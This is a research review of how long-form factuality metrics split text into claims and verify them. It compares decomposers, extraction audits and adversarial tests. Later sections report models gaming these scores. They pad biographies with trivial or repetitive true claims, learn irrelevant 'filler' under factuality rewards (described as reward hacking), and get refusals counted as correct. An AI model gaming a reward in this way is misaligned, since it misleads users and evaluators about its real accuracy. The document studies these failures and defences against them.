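Adding context changed these scores far more than varying granularity did. Scores from the five prompts in Wanner and colleagues' first experiment differed by at most 2.3 points on the same biographies, while adding context raised the score by 12 to 16 points. Combining their earlier R-ND decomposer with the molecular method raised the score by a similar amount, from 33.0% to 46.0%. DnDScore ranks all 12 models in the same order as when the verifier sees only the short subclaims. A variant that adds context before splitting changes the order, moving ChatGPT from second place to fourth.

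Adding context raised the share of approved claims in this experiment but lowered it in the experiment on shared names. This is probably because the verifier here always has the right person's Wikipedia page, so a vague claim is more likely to be rejected than to match somebody else. When the verifier judged rewritten claims instead of short ones, 16.3% of verdicts changed from false to true and 3.3% from true to false. Almost half of the changes to true involved a replaced pronoun, which is odd because FActScore's prompt already names the person. The verifier, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2023, apparently made poor use of the name, and a stronger model might depend less on the rewriting.

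Some of the rise may also come from a more lenient verifier. DnDScore's context usually repeats the claim as a statement of fact, and a weak verifier could take that as evidence. Adding the context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. The largest proportional gains went to the two least accurate writers, Dolly 12B and StableLM 7B, whose scores roughly doubled. Rewriting StableLM's claims raised its score only from 15.1% to 18.0%, but showing the verifier both versions raised it to 29.4%. Wanner and colleagues would instead say that a weak model's text contains many false details, which make the rewritten claims fail, and that DnDScore keeps those details from affecting the verdict on the short subclaim. The published scores fit both explanations. On the Reddit questions, however, researchers had selected some of the reference documents at random,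 so an approval rate of 91% looks too high.

Human judgments support adding context but don't settle whether the verifier should see both versions of a claim. Wanner and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human judgments on 100 Reddit subclaims whose verdict had changed after rewriting. The two agreed on 16% of the short subclaims and 77% of the rewritten ones. With DnDScore, which shows the verifier both versions, agreement was 76%, no better than with the rewritten claim alone. The sample also leaves out claims that failed in both versions and passed only under DnDScore, where any leniency would be easiest to see.

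DnDScore uses only about 14% more input than FActScore, because the reference documents make up most of the text given to the verifier. Wanner and colleagues did not test how DnDScore performs when a search has to find the right page first.

### Partial credit for details

*TriQua* also separates a claim from its context, but it scores the context too. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches dates, places or conditions as qualifiers. For example, a text might state that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding overseas departments. *TriQua* stores the first statement as a simple fact and the second as a base fact about the population with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion.

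The verifier receives the base fact and its qualifiers together, so it can check the right population figure. If it rejects the fact, it marks the words that are wrong. Each base fact and each qualifier counts as one unit, and the score is the share of units without an error. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 75% (3 of 4 units). VeriScore keeps the whole population statement as one claim, so it would give the text 50% (1 of 2 claims). *TriQua* also counts repeated units only once, which avoids the double counting in the Tarantino example.

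On 157 human-checked ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, the score with partial credit differed from the human score by an average of about 8 percentage points per biography. Scoring each fact as all or nothing increased the difference to between 9 and 10 points, and VeriScore's was just under 9. These results held for five language models. Partial credit therefore brings the score only one or two points closer to human judgment, and without it the qualifiers had no advantage over VeriScore. *TriQua* does not report whether partial credit raises or lowers scores on average.

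The comparison probably favours partial credit, because the human scores come from FActScore's short facts, and a method that counts small units will tend to give scores closer to a reference that does the same. Biographies also suit the format well, since they consist mostly of people, places and dates.

The scoring rule may be weak because it marks down only the units that contain an error the verifier has flagged. If a text says that someone won a prize in Stockholm in 1930 and there was no such prize, the text could still get two-thirds of the credit for the year and the place unless the verifier flags them too.

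Splitting short claims lowered scores even with qualifiers. On a collection of fact-checking datasets that supply the evidence with each claim, the largest model had an F1 of 86.2% on unsplit claims, 85.9% with *TriQua* and 83.6% with VeriScore. The gap was wider with a smaller model, which had an F1 of 87.6% on unsplit claims and 83.5% with *TriQua*. *TriQua* tended to reject too many claims because one rejected fact was enough to reject the whole claim.

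### Checking the pieces against the whole claim

Another way to restore context is to go back to the original claim after checking its parts. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) does this with a procedure called SIFT. A model searches the evidence for passages that match as many as six parts of a claim (who, what, when, where, why and how) and combines the results into a verdict. It then checks whether any passage supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and changes the verdict if necessary. This second check, called claim-conditioned re-scoring, does not rewrite any subclaims.

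They also tried a version with ordinary atomic facts, in which the verifier judges each fact a second time with the full claim as context. The table averages their published results over three small models (4 to 9 billion parameters) and four datasets. The last column gives the share of "supported" verdicts for which an entailment model agreed that the cited evidence supports the whole claim.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Cited evidence supports the claim |
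|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Six fixed parts | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| Six fixed parts, re-scored | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| Atomic facts | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Atomic facts, re-scored | 75.7% | 60.1% |

Splitting claims into six fixed parts reduced accuracy most on short claims. On FEVER, a dataset of short claims about facts in Wikipedia, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, and re-scoring raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting reduced accuracy, re-scoring recovered 53% of the loss. Splitting into atomic facts did not reduce accuracy on average, probably because a short claim can stay in one piece. Dey and Collomosse still use the six parts because later stages of their system need a fixed set.

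When the verifier judged atomic facts, also showing it the full claim raised average accuracy by two points. But it approved more claims, and the cited evidence was less likely to support them. DnDScore carries the same risk, since it also shows the verifier a longer statement containing the fact it is judging. The extra approvals suggest that scoring long texts this way would raise their factual precision scores, but Dey and Collomosse judged only single claims.

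## Audits of what extraction keeps, drops and adds

A verifier can check only the claims that the decomposer extracts, and the choice of which statements count as claims can change a score even more than added context does. This choice was the main reason the medical answers scored so much higher with VeriScore's decomposer than with FActScore's.

The same answer can get different accuracy scores depending on whether the decomposer extracts its uncheckable statements and how the verifier treats them. Suppose an answer about a seaside town contains ten statements. Five are checkable, and four of those are true. The other five are opinions, advice and vague praise, such as "the harbour is charming" and "visitors should book early". If the decomposer skips these five, the answer scores 4/5, or 80%. If it extracts them and the verifier rejects everything it cannot confirm, the score is 4/10,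 or 40%. A lenient verifier might instead accept all five, because travel websites are full of praise and advice, and the score would then be 9/10, or 90%.

### Extracting everything or only verifiable claims

FActScore and SAFE use almost the same prompt to extract every statement in a sentence. Song and colleagues tested SAFE on a wider range of texts than biographies. It extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no public source could confirm, and "All My Sons has key themes", which is too vague to be false.

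VeriScore's prompt instructs the model to extract only verifiable claims and ignore opinions, advice and fiction. If a sentence contains nothing else, the model returns "No verifiable claim" and the sentence has no effect on precision.

To test this rule, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and ChatGPT conversations. For each text, three raters compared VeriScore's list of claims with SAFE's. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those preferences were slight. The raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. The raters did not count the facts that each list left out. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check.

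Song and colleagues also counted the claims VeriScore extracted per sentence from GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompt. It extracted 0.03 for short stories, 0.92 for everyday ChatGPT requests, 1.90 for history questions and 2.08 for biographies. The order makes sense, and the near-zero figure for stories shows that VeriScore rarely extracts fictional statements as factual claims, but these counts don't measure how many checkable facts it missed in the history answers.

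A claim can also look verifiable but lack the details needed to check it. For example, VeriScore extracted the claim that a journal had published a systematic review in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine. The annotators could not tell whether this was true because the claim did not identify the review.

The share of a text that counts as factual depends on how a factual claim is defined. For *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), Zhang, Fan and colleagues had people sort 2,907 sentences from 500 long answers in Chinese. They labelled 85% of the sentences as facts, 9% as opinions and 2% as instructions. When Metropolitansky and Larson had people label sentences from the 396 Bing Chat (now Copilot) answers, only 63% contained a factual claim. The two studies used different texts and different definitions. Zhang and colleagues count any description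 of an existing thing or event as a fact, while the guidelines for the Bing Chat answers exclude generic statements and most sentences that merely introduce a list.

### How Claimify decides what to extract

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, takes a question and its answer and splits the answer into sentences. It then runs each sentence, along with some of the surrounding sentences, through three prompts.

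In the first prompt, for selection, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and cuts the rest. In a sentence about how an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, Claimify removed "mind blowing" and kept the number. It dropped a sentence saying that a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", because this was speculation. It also dropped a sentence about "many archaeological discoveries" having changed our understanding of history, because the sentence didn't name any.

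The second prompt, for disambiguation, asks the model to look for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the model can pick the second reading. The test is whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning.

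When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. One discarded sentence cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best answers to the climate crisis because it emits no greenhouse gas, and that it could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". The model couldn't determine which year "now" was, or whether the prediction came from CNN or from the writer. Because the whole sentence was discarded, the statement about emissions also went unchecked.

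The third prompt splits what remains into claims that can stand alone. Claimify puts brackets around any context it has inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which words the model added to the original sentence.

Discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense because if the model guesses the wrong reading, the verifier will judge a claim that isn't in the text. But the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Another discarded item was "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project, but on either reading someone announced the winning project on that date. If the date were wrong, Claimify would miss the error. A milder rule could keep whatever is the same under every reading.

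### What four methods kept from the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on the Bing Chat answers, using GPT-4o for all four. They then used GPT-4o to test the extracted claims for faithfulness and coverage.

For faithfulness, GPT-4o judged whether each claim followed from its sentence, the context and the question. For coverage, it first broke each sentence into small "elements" and marked which ones were verifiable. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable and "iconic" is not. In a second prompt, GPT-4o checked which elements appeared in the claims. If the claims were only that the flag is iconic and has "numerous" stars and stripes, they would miss both numbers and include the opinion.

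| Method | Claims | Faithful claims | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Sentences without a claim left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 2.7% |

The last column uses human labels. An unverifiable element counts as left out if the claims don't mention it or only imply it.

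DnD captured the most, but it also extracted claims from 97% of the sentences in which people had found none, and SAFE did so from 94%. Neither prompt tells the model what to do with such a sentence, so the model usually extracts something. About 3,000 of DnD's claims were unfaithful, compared with about 60 of VeriScore's.

By contrast, almost everything VeriScore extracted was faithful and checkable, but it missed 44% of the verifiable elements and extracted nothing from 32% of the sentences that contained a factual claim. Likewise, it extracted no claims from some of the medical answers. Claimify captured as much as SAFE while leaving out most of the opinions and advice, so a selection step doesn't have to reduce coverage much.

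### How missing claims affect the score

Low coverage biases factual precision only when the decomposer misses true and false statements at different rates. Suppose a text makes 100 checkable statements, of which 20 are false, for a true precision of 80%. If a decomposer captures 56 of them at random, about 45 will be true and 11 false, and the score will still be about 80%. If it captures 50 true statements and only 6 false ones, the score rises to 89% because most of the false statements never reached the verifier.

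Omissions are unlikely to be random, because decomposers tend to drop statements that are vague, mixed with opinion or hard to interpret. Such statements could be false more or less often than a plain date. The coverage test recorded which elements each method missed but not whether they were true, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Even when the score is accurate, a reader who relies on the list of claims to find errors will miss 9 of the 20 errors in this example.

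F1@K doesn't reveal the problem either, because VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted per answer. If a decomposer misses half the claims in every answer, the number of supported claims and K both fall by half, so recall stays the same. This also holds in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which sets K to the median number of supported claims instead.

### How far to trust these figures

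The audit covers one set of answers from one product, and Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own method, Claimify. The human labels also depend partly on their judgment, because one of them was among the three annotators and that author's label generally prevailed in disagreements. The annotation guidelines resemble Claimify's idea of a claim. For instance, they count a sentence that praises a partnership between two companies as containing the claim that the partnership exists. Claimify's selection step is designed to keep such claims, while a method with a narrower idea of a claim is scored lower for skipping them.

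GPT-4o was both the extractor and the judge. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of detail, that detail may be missing from both its claims and its list of elements, which would make coverage look too high for every method. The element coverage figures also exclude the 19% of sentences where GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to verify. These are probably the borderline cases, where the choice of method matters most.

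The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels and disagreed with 5 of its 80 faithfulness labels and 3% of its coverage labels. An error rate of 6% makes the gap between 99.0% and 99.2% meaningless and leaves some doubt about SAFE's 96.6%. Labeling errors are less likely to explain DnD's ten-point deficit or the 31-point coverage gap between Claimify and VeriScore, though some of the coverage gap comes from the definition of a claim.

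These results may also be out of date, because VeriScore is still in use with newer models. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, runs it with GPT-5. A stronger model might miss less with the same prompt, but it might also apply the narrow definition more strictly, and it would take a new audit to find out.

### A manual check that found almost nothing wrong

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a much more favorable result for extraction. Two authors checked 410 claims against the 15 answers they came from and found only one that was unfaithful. They also found 13 claims that needed more context to make sense and three facts missing from the extracted claims.

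The study's faithfulness result mostly agrees with the larger audit. Among 410 claims, about four would be unfaithful at Claimify's error rate and about 45 at DnD's. The study found one, and the difference between one and four could easily be chance. It split its texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than GPT-4o. The task was also easier, because the texts were biographies and lists of facts about things like mountains and chemical elements, with far less advice and speculation than the Bing Chat answers.

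The results for coverage are further apart. If extraction had captured only 92% of the content, as DnD did, the two readers should have found roughly 35 missing facts. Simpler texts would explain some of the difference. The claims were also very fine-grained, at about five per sentence compared with roughly two for Claimify, and a list that repeats itself is less likely to omit something entirely. The method of checking for omissions matters too. Metropolitansky and Larson listed the elements of each sentence separately and compared the claims with that list. Someone who reads an answer next to a long, sensible list of claims can easily conclude that the list is complete.

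In the manual check, opinions and other unverifiable statements also did not count as mistakes. The study used a model to classify the extracted claims as objective or subjective, and evaluated only the objective ones. An advantage of selecting claims after splitting is that anyone can inspect the rejected claims. Claimify selects before splitting, so much of the material it rejects never becomes a claim.

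### Automatic measures of extraction quality

Reading claims by hand is slow, so several researchers have tried to automate it. Huang trained an entailment model to calculate completeness, correctness and semantic entropy, using data from 180 Wikipedia summaries that a model had split until nothing was left to split. On test examples made the same way, the trained model was 99.1% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the best existing entailment model, which had no such training. On two standard entailment datasets, though, the trained model reached only 83% and 72%, while several existing models scored 92% to 95%. It seems to have learned the style of its training data and may be much less reliable on other texts.

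Huang then used the three measures as rewards to train a decomposer. Training raised semantic entropy slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28, and left completeness and correctness almost unchanged. On the datasets that Tang and colleagues used to test MiniCheck, all seven verifiers did worse with the new decomposer's splits than with GPT-4's splits or with whole claims. MiniCheck-FT5, for example, scored 72.4%, 0.9 points lower than with GPT-4's splits and 2.3 points lower than on whole claims. Huang attributes the losses to the strict rule, but it cannot be the only cause, because the same rule applied to GPT-4's splits, which did better.

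*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds a more concrete test of whether the names, dates and numbers in a sentence all appear somewhere in its claims. On Wikipedia sentences, four models kept more than 99% of these details. On news items made of a headline and a short description, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 84%, and the three smaller models kept 82% to 95%. Tran and colleagues suggest this is because news packs more details into each sentence. When a second prompt listed the missing details, Gemini's figure rose to 99.8%. The test looks for matching text, so some details counted as missing may only have changed form. Still, it is an easy way to catch dropped details, such as numbers, that a fact-checker often needs.

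A list of claims can pass this test and still lose part of the meaning. Tran and colleagues split the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The split gets a perfect score because it keeps the time and neither claim is compound. But it drops the causal link between the crash and the outage, so both claims would still be true if a power cut had taken the website offline.

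Their other main measure, Semantic-F1, compares a list of claims with a reference list. It uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, so that a paraphrase still counts as a match. Tran and colleagues report that it "outperforms" word overlap by 15 to 32 points, but this only means that its scores are higher, which doesn't make it more accurate. One of their examples is also puzzling, because they give an overlap score of zero to two sentences that both contain the words "a member of the Riksdag since 1998". Counting shared words in the usual way would give about 0.54.

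Agreement with human judgments is the better test of the measure. Annotators compared 82 pairs of decompositions, and Semantic-F1 matched the majority's preference in 45, compared with 34 for word overlap, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Different claims can also have nearly identical embeddings. In another example from the paper, "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" have a similarity of about 0.94, which is above the 0.92 threshold at which the paper's system treats two claims as duplicates and removes one.

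### Extracting and checking in one step

VeriScore is thorough but slow. An average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so scoring it takes 14 model calls for extraction, 23 searches and 23 more model calls for verification. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) put the total time at about 100 seconds in *VeriFastScore*. Their version is 6.6 times as fast. It searches once per sentence and gives all the results, along with the whole answer, to a single model. That model, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on VeriScore's output, writes out the claims and their verdicts together.

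The two methods' scores correlate at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for models' average scores. Agreement on individual claims is weaker.

| VeriScore's claims | Share |
|---|---|
| In VeriFastScore's list with the same verdict | 66.0% |
| In the list with a different verdict | 17.6% |
| Missing from the list | 15.0% |

VeriScore and VeriFastScore gave different verdicts on about one in five of the claims that both extracted. Their average scores can still agree, because a true claim marked false offsets a false claim marked true. VeriFastScore is therefore better for comparing models over many answers than for showing a reader which claim is wrong. Some of this disagreement would occur even without VeriFastScore's shortcut, since Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore often extracts different claims when run twice on the same text.

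The comparison also treats VeriScore's output as correct. VeriFastScore learned what to count as a claim from that output, so it probably skips many of the same statements. Its correlation with VeriScore cannot reveal errors that both miss.

VeriFastScore's formula is also slightly different. As Rajendhran and colleagues print it, recall counts all the claims in an answer, whereas VeriScore counts only the supported ones. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 5 of them supported, and K is 20. VeriScore's formula gives an F1 of 0.25 and VeriFastScore's gives 0.40, because the second formula gives credit for length even when most of the answer is unsupported.

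Extracting claims from a whole answer at once seems to be hard without special training. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task with a few worked examples, it missed 71% of VeriScore's claims, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.33. GPT-4o had to find the claims and judge them against thousands of words of search results in the same step, so this doesn't show how well it would do at extraction alone. FaStFact and the grader in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also extract claims from more than one sentence at a time. Stronger models probably miss fewer claims, but a published error rate based on claims extracted this way covers only those the model found.

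## Adversarial tests: padded texts and true claims that mislead together

Even if the decomposer finds every claim and the verifier judges each one correctly, a bad text can still get a high score. A writer can pad it with statements that are almost certain to be true, or arrange true statements so that together they mislead. Researchers have tested both methods, and some have seen models learn to pad during training without anyone intending it.

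### Padding a biography with safe claims

Because every subclaim counts equally, each safe statement raises the score a little. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can raise its score this way. They took five people from the FActScore data and wrote two bad biographies of each. One was uninformative. The other repeated easy facts in different words and listed several possibilities where a fact was uncertain. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, then wrote many more texts in both styles. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts, then asked the tuned models for biographies using the ordinary prompt.

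| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose, Mistral's FActScore rose 29 points when its biographies contained almost no information. GPT-2 can produce few true facts about most people, but its nearly empty biographies also scored far above Mistral's normal ones. Repeating facts didn't work as a way to inflate GPT-2's score, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat it.

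The weakness appears with more than one prompt. With the finer R-ND decomposer, Mistral's normal biographies scored 53.9% and its uninformative ones 75.9%. The gain was only about seven points on cultural and geographic topics, where normal texts already scored around 80% and so had less room to rise.

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and gave each supported subclaim a 50% chance of being replaced with a false one. They then added sentences from the tuned models. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

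### How Core chooses which subclaims to count

Core selects which of the decomposer's subclaims the verifier checks. It gives each subclaim a weight, then looks for the set with the largest total weight that meets two conditions. No subclaim in the set may entail another, which removes repetition, and a chosen minimum share of the set must be faithful to the source sentences.

The weight measures how surprising a subclaim is to someone who knows only trivial things about the subject:

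w = −log P(subclaim | trivial statements)

For biographies, the trivial statements include that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. P comes from a model trained to estimate such probabilities. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.01 if P is 0.99 and 4.6 if P is 0.01. Core also drops any subclaim that a trivial statement entails.

Core removes the two trivial subclaims about Ada Lovell, so the score for that invented sentence falls from 83% to 75%.

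The cumulative list is harder. Its longest entry, "was an Irish chemist born in Cork in 1902", entails all the others. Core can keep that entry alone, which gives a score of 0% because the year is wrong, or it can keep both "was an Irish chemist born in Cork" and "was born in 1902", which gives 50%. If the year is statistically independent of the other details, the two options have the same total weight, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A small error in the estimated probabilities could therefore move the score by 50 points.

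Jiang and colleagues let Core select a combined claim over its parts so that a model can't earn credit by listing every possible answer. Suppose a model states that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails. If the claims are counted separately, one is true, so the model gets 50% for a guess. The combined claim is nearly impossible, which gives it a very large weight, so Core keeps it and the score is zero.

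The meaning of the scores after filtering is less clear. There was no independent figure for the accuracy of these texts, so the test was whether bad texts scored below normal ones. They did, but nothing shows that 36.2% is the right score for an uninformative biography. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3% and that of uninformative ones from 83.6% to 4.2%. The 4.2% probably reflects how little information the answers contained rather than how much of it was false. Researchers who tested Core on doctors' replies found that it can also remove many valid medical claims.

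The tuned models had also learned to exploit scoring without Core. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model against the filtered score, and they acknowledge that Core may not stop every attack. An obvious way around it is to pad a text with true, specific, distinct facts that have nothing to do with the question. Core's formula can include a relevance check, but a filter that checks only for surprise and repetition would let such facts through.

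### Models trained on factuality scores

Some models learned to produce irrelevant facts when researchers used a factuality score as a training reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give an example from their early experiments in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

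Their reward has three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

As before, S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The first part is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero, but it also favours long answers. An answer whose only claim is true gets 0.5 from the first part, while an answer with 19 claims, all true, gets 0.95.

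Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
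| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision wrote the least useful answers. It raised both precision and detail by adding general statements that were correct but barely relevant to the question. Adding the judge's preference to the reward lowered precision by only a point or two and brought the win rate back above 50%. The problem returned when detail was given more weight.

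The preference term may look slightly better than it is, because a model judges which answer is better in both the reward and the final test. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using different judges, Llama in training and GPT-4o in testing. But they had no human ratings, and a preference between answers reflects overall quality, not just relevance.

Amatya and colleagues later retrained this method, which they call FactGRPO, as one of the five they compared. They found that the reward rises with the amount of "filler" in a biography, their term for claims that are supported but don't address the prompt. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

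Their figures show that the reward could encourage filler, but are weak evidence that it did so in their own training run. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that write long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On more general questions, FactGRPO lost 15.3 points and the untrained model lost 12.7. Language models seem to produce filler ordinarily, and this run didn't clearly make it worse. The run was also only a tenth as long as the original training, which may not have been enough for the model to learn to add filler.

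The automatic relevance check exaggerates these losses. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that the check was right for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

A stricter reward pushes models towards short answers instead. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long answer credit for accuracy only if every claim in it was supported. On FActScore biographies, one version of the trained Qwen3-4B model made 8.0 claims per answer, down from 16.6 before training. The share of claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, and the share of answers with no errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%.

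Much of the last increase may come from refusals. Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as fully correct, and they report that their trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of these questions. If all the refusals contained no claims, only about 14% of the prompts produced a biography without errors. The biographies the model did write would then have averaged about 11 claims, which is fewer than before, but by less than half. Declining to write about an unfamiliar person is often the right choice, but counting refusals as correct makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. The reward included a small penalty for thin answers, which did not prevent the drop in length.

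### Measuring what an answer should contain

Another defence against padding is to give more credit for important facts. *Beyond Precision*, which measures recall by how many relevant facts an answer covers, takes these reference facts from retrieved documents. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The ratings determine the fact's importance:

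importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. Suppose α and β are both 1 and there are three reference facts about Ada Lovell.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She was born in 1901. | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
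| She kept a cat. | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that mentions only her profession has a weighted recall of 2.00/3.50, or 57%, while one that mentions only the cat scores 7%. Without weights, both would score 33%. Statements such as "she was a person" add nothing to recall, since they are unlikely to be on the list.

Recall limits the benefit of padding but doesn't remove it, because the final score, F1, still combines recall with ordinary precision. If an answer has 50% precision and 50% recall, its F1 is 50%. Padding it with trivial truths until precision reaches 90% raises F1 to 64% without adding useful information. Padding can't raise F1 above 2R/(1 + R), where R is the recall. That limit is 67% in this example, and zero for an answer that covers none of the reference facts.

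*Beyond Precision* did not test padded texts, and its results suggest that its reference lists were incomplete. The lists averaged between 7 and 11 facts per question, while models typically made several times as many claims. GPT-4o mini's biographies had a precision of only 13.3%, which is so low that the retrieved evidence probably lacked many true facts. If so, the reference lists lacked them too. The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true for biographies and for LongForm, a mixed set of prompts, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on the LongFact questions.

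A training reward based only on coverage has the opposite weakness, since a model can earn it by including everything. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cover a list of required points for each medical question. Its answers became more complete but also longer, with more errors and unnecessary content. A judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time.

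Their alternative, FORK, combines coverage with a stricter form of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. Unlike ordinary precision, this stricter form falls when a model adds a true but useless sentence. Each required point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if three sentences make the same point, each gets a third. A model then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. With FORK as the reward, the win rate rose to 68.0% while coverage stayed about the same.

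However, sharing the credit could penalize a good explanation. If an essential point takes three sentences to explain, all three could fall below the threshold, including the one that would have stayed above it in a shorter answer. Ryu and colleagues also found that the models they considered as graders agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary, though they agreed more about which were correct.

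*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discourages padding more directly, by combining a checklist of facts prepared before training with a penalty for answers that are too long or repetitive.

Correct details can also hide a wrong answer when nobody is trying to game the score. A model asked how many planets the solar system has might answer "nine" and then describe the planets correctly, so nearly every subclaim would be true. To create such cases, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had a model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. Their VITAL metrics use only the subclaims that a model labels vital to the question. These are the results for questions with a single answer.

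| Measure | Normal answers | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital subclaims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital subclaim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall of vital reference facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

A wrong answer to the question lowered FActScore by only 6 points but lowered precision on vital subclaims by 24. Omitting the answer lowered recall but didn't change either precision measure, since a claim that isn't in the text can't be false.

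VITAL's strictest measure flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the normal ones, though some of those may have contained real errors. On open-ended requests such as biographies, the differences were much smaller. Falsifying a key fact lowered precision on vital subclaims by 7 points, compared with 5 for FActScore. A biography has no single most important fact, and the model labelled about 11 subclaims vital in each normal answer, so one error had less effect.

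### Two people in one biography

The measures discussed so far score claims on whether they are true, new or important. A text can score well on all three and still be false because of how it combines its claims. The simplest case is a biography that merges two people with the same name.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) show how easily models combine true claims about different people into a misleading biography. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave a model the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. But the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was an American football coach. Every subclaim in the biography has support on one of their pages, so its FActScore is 100%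 even though it describes a man who never existed.

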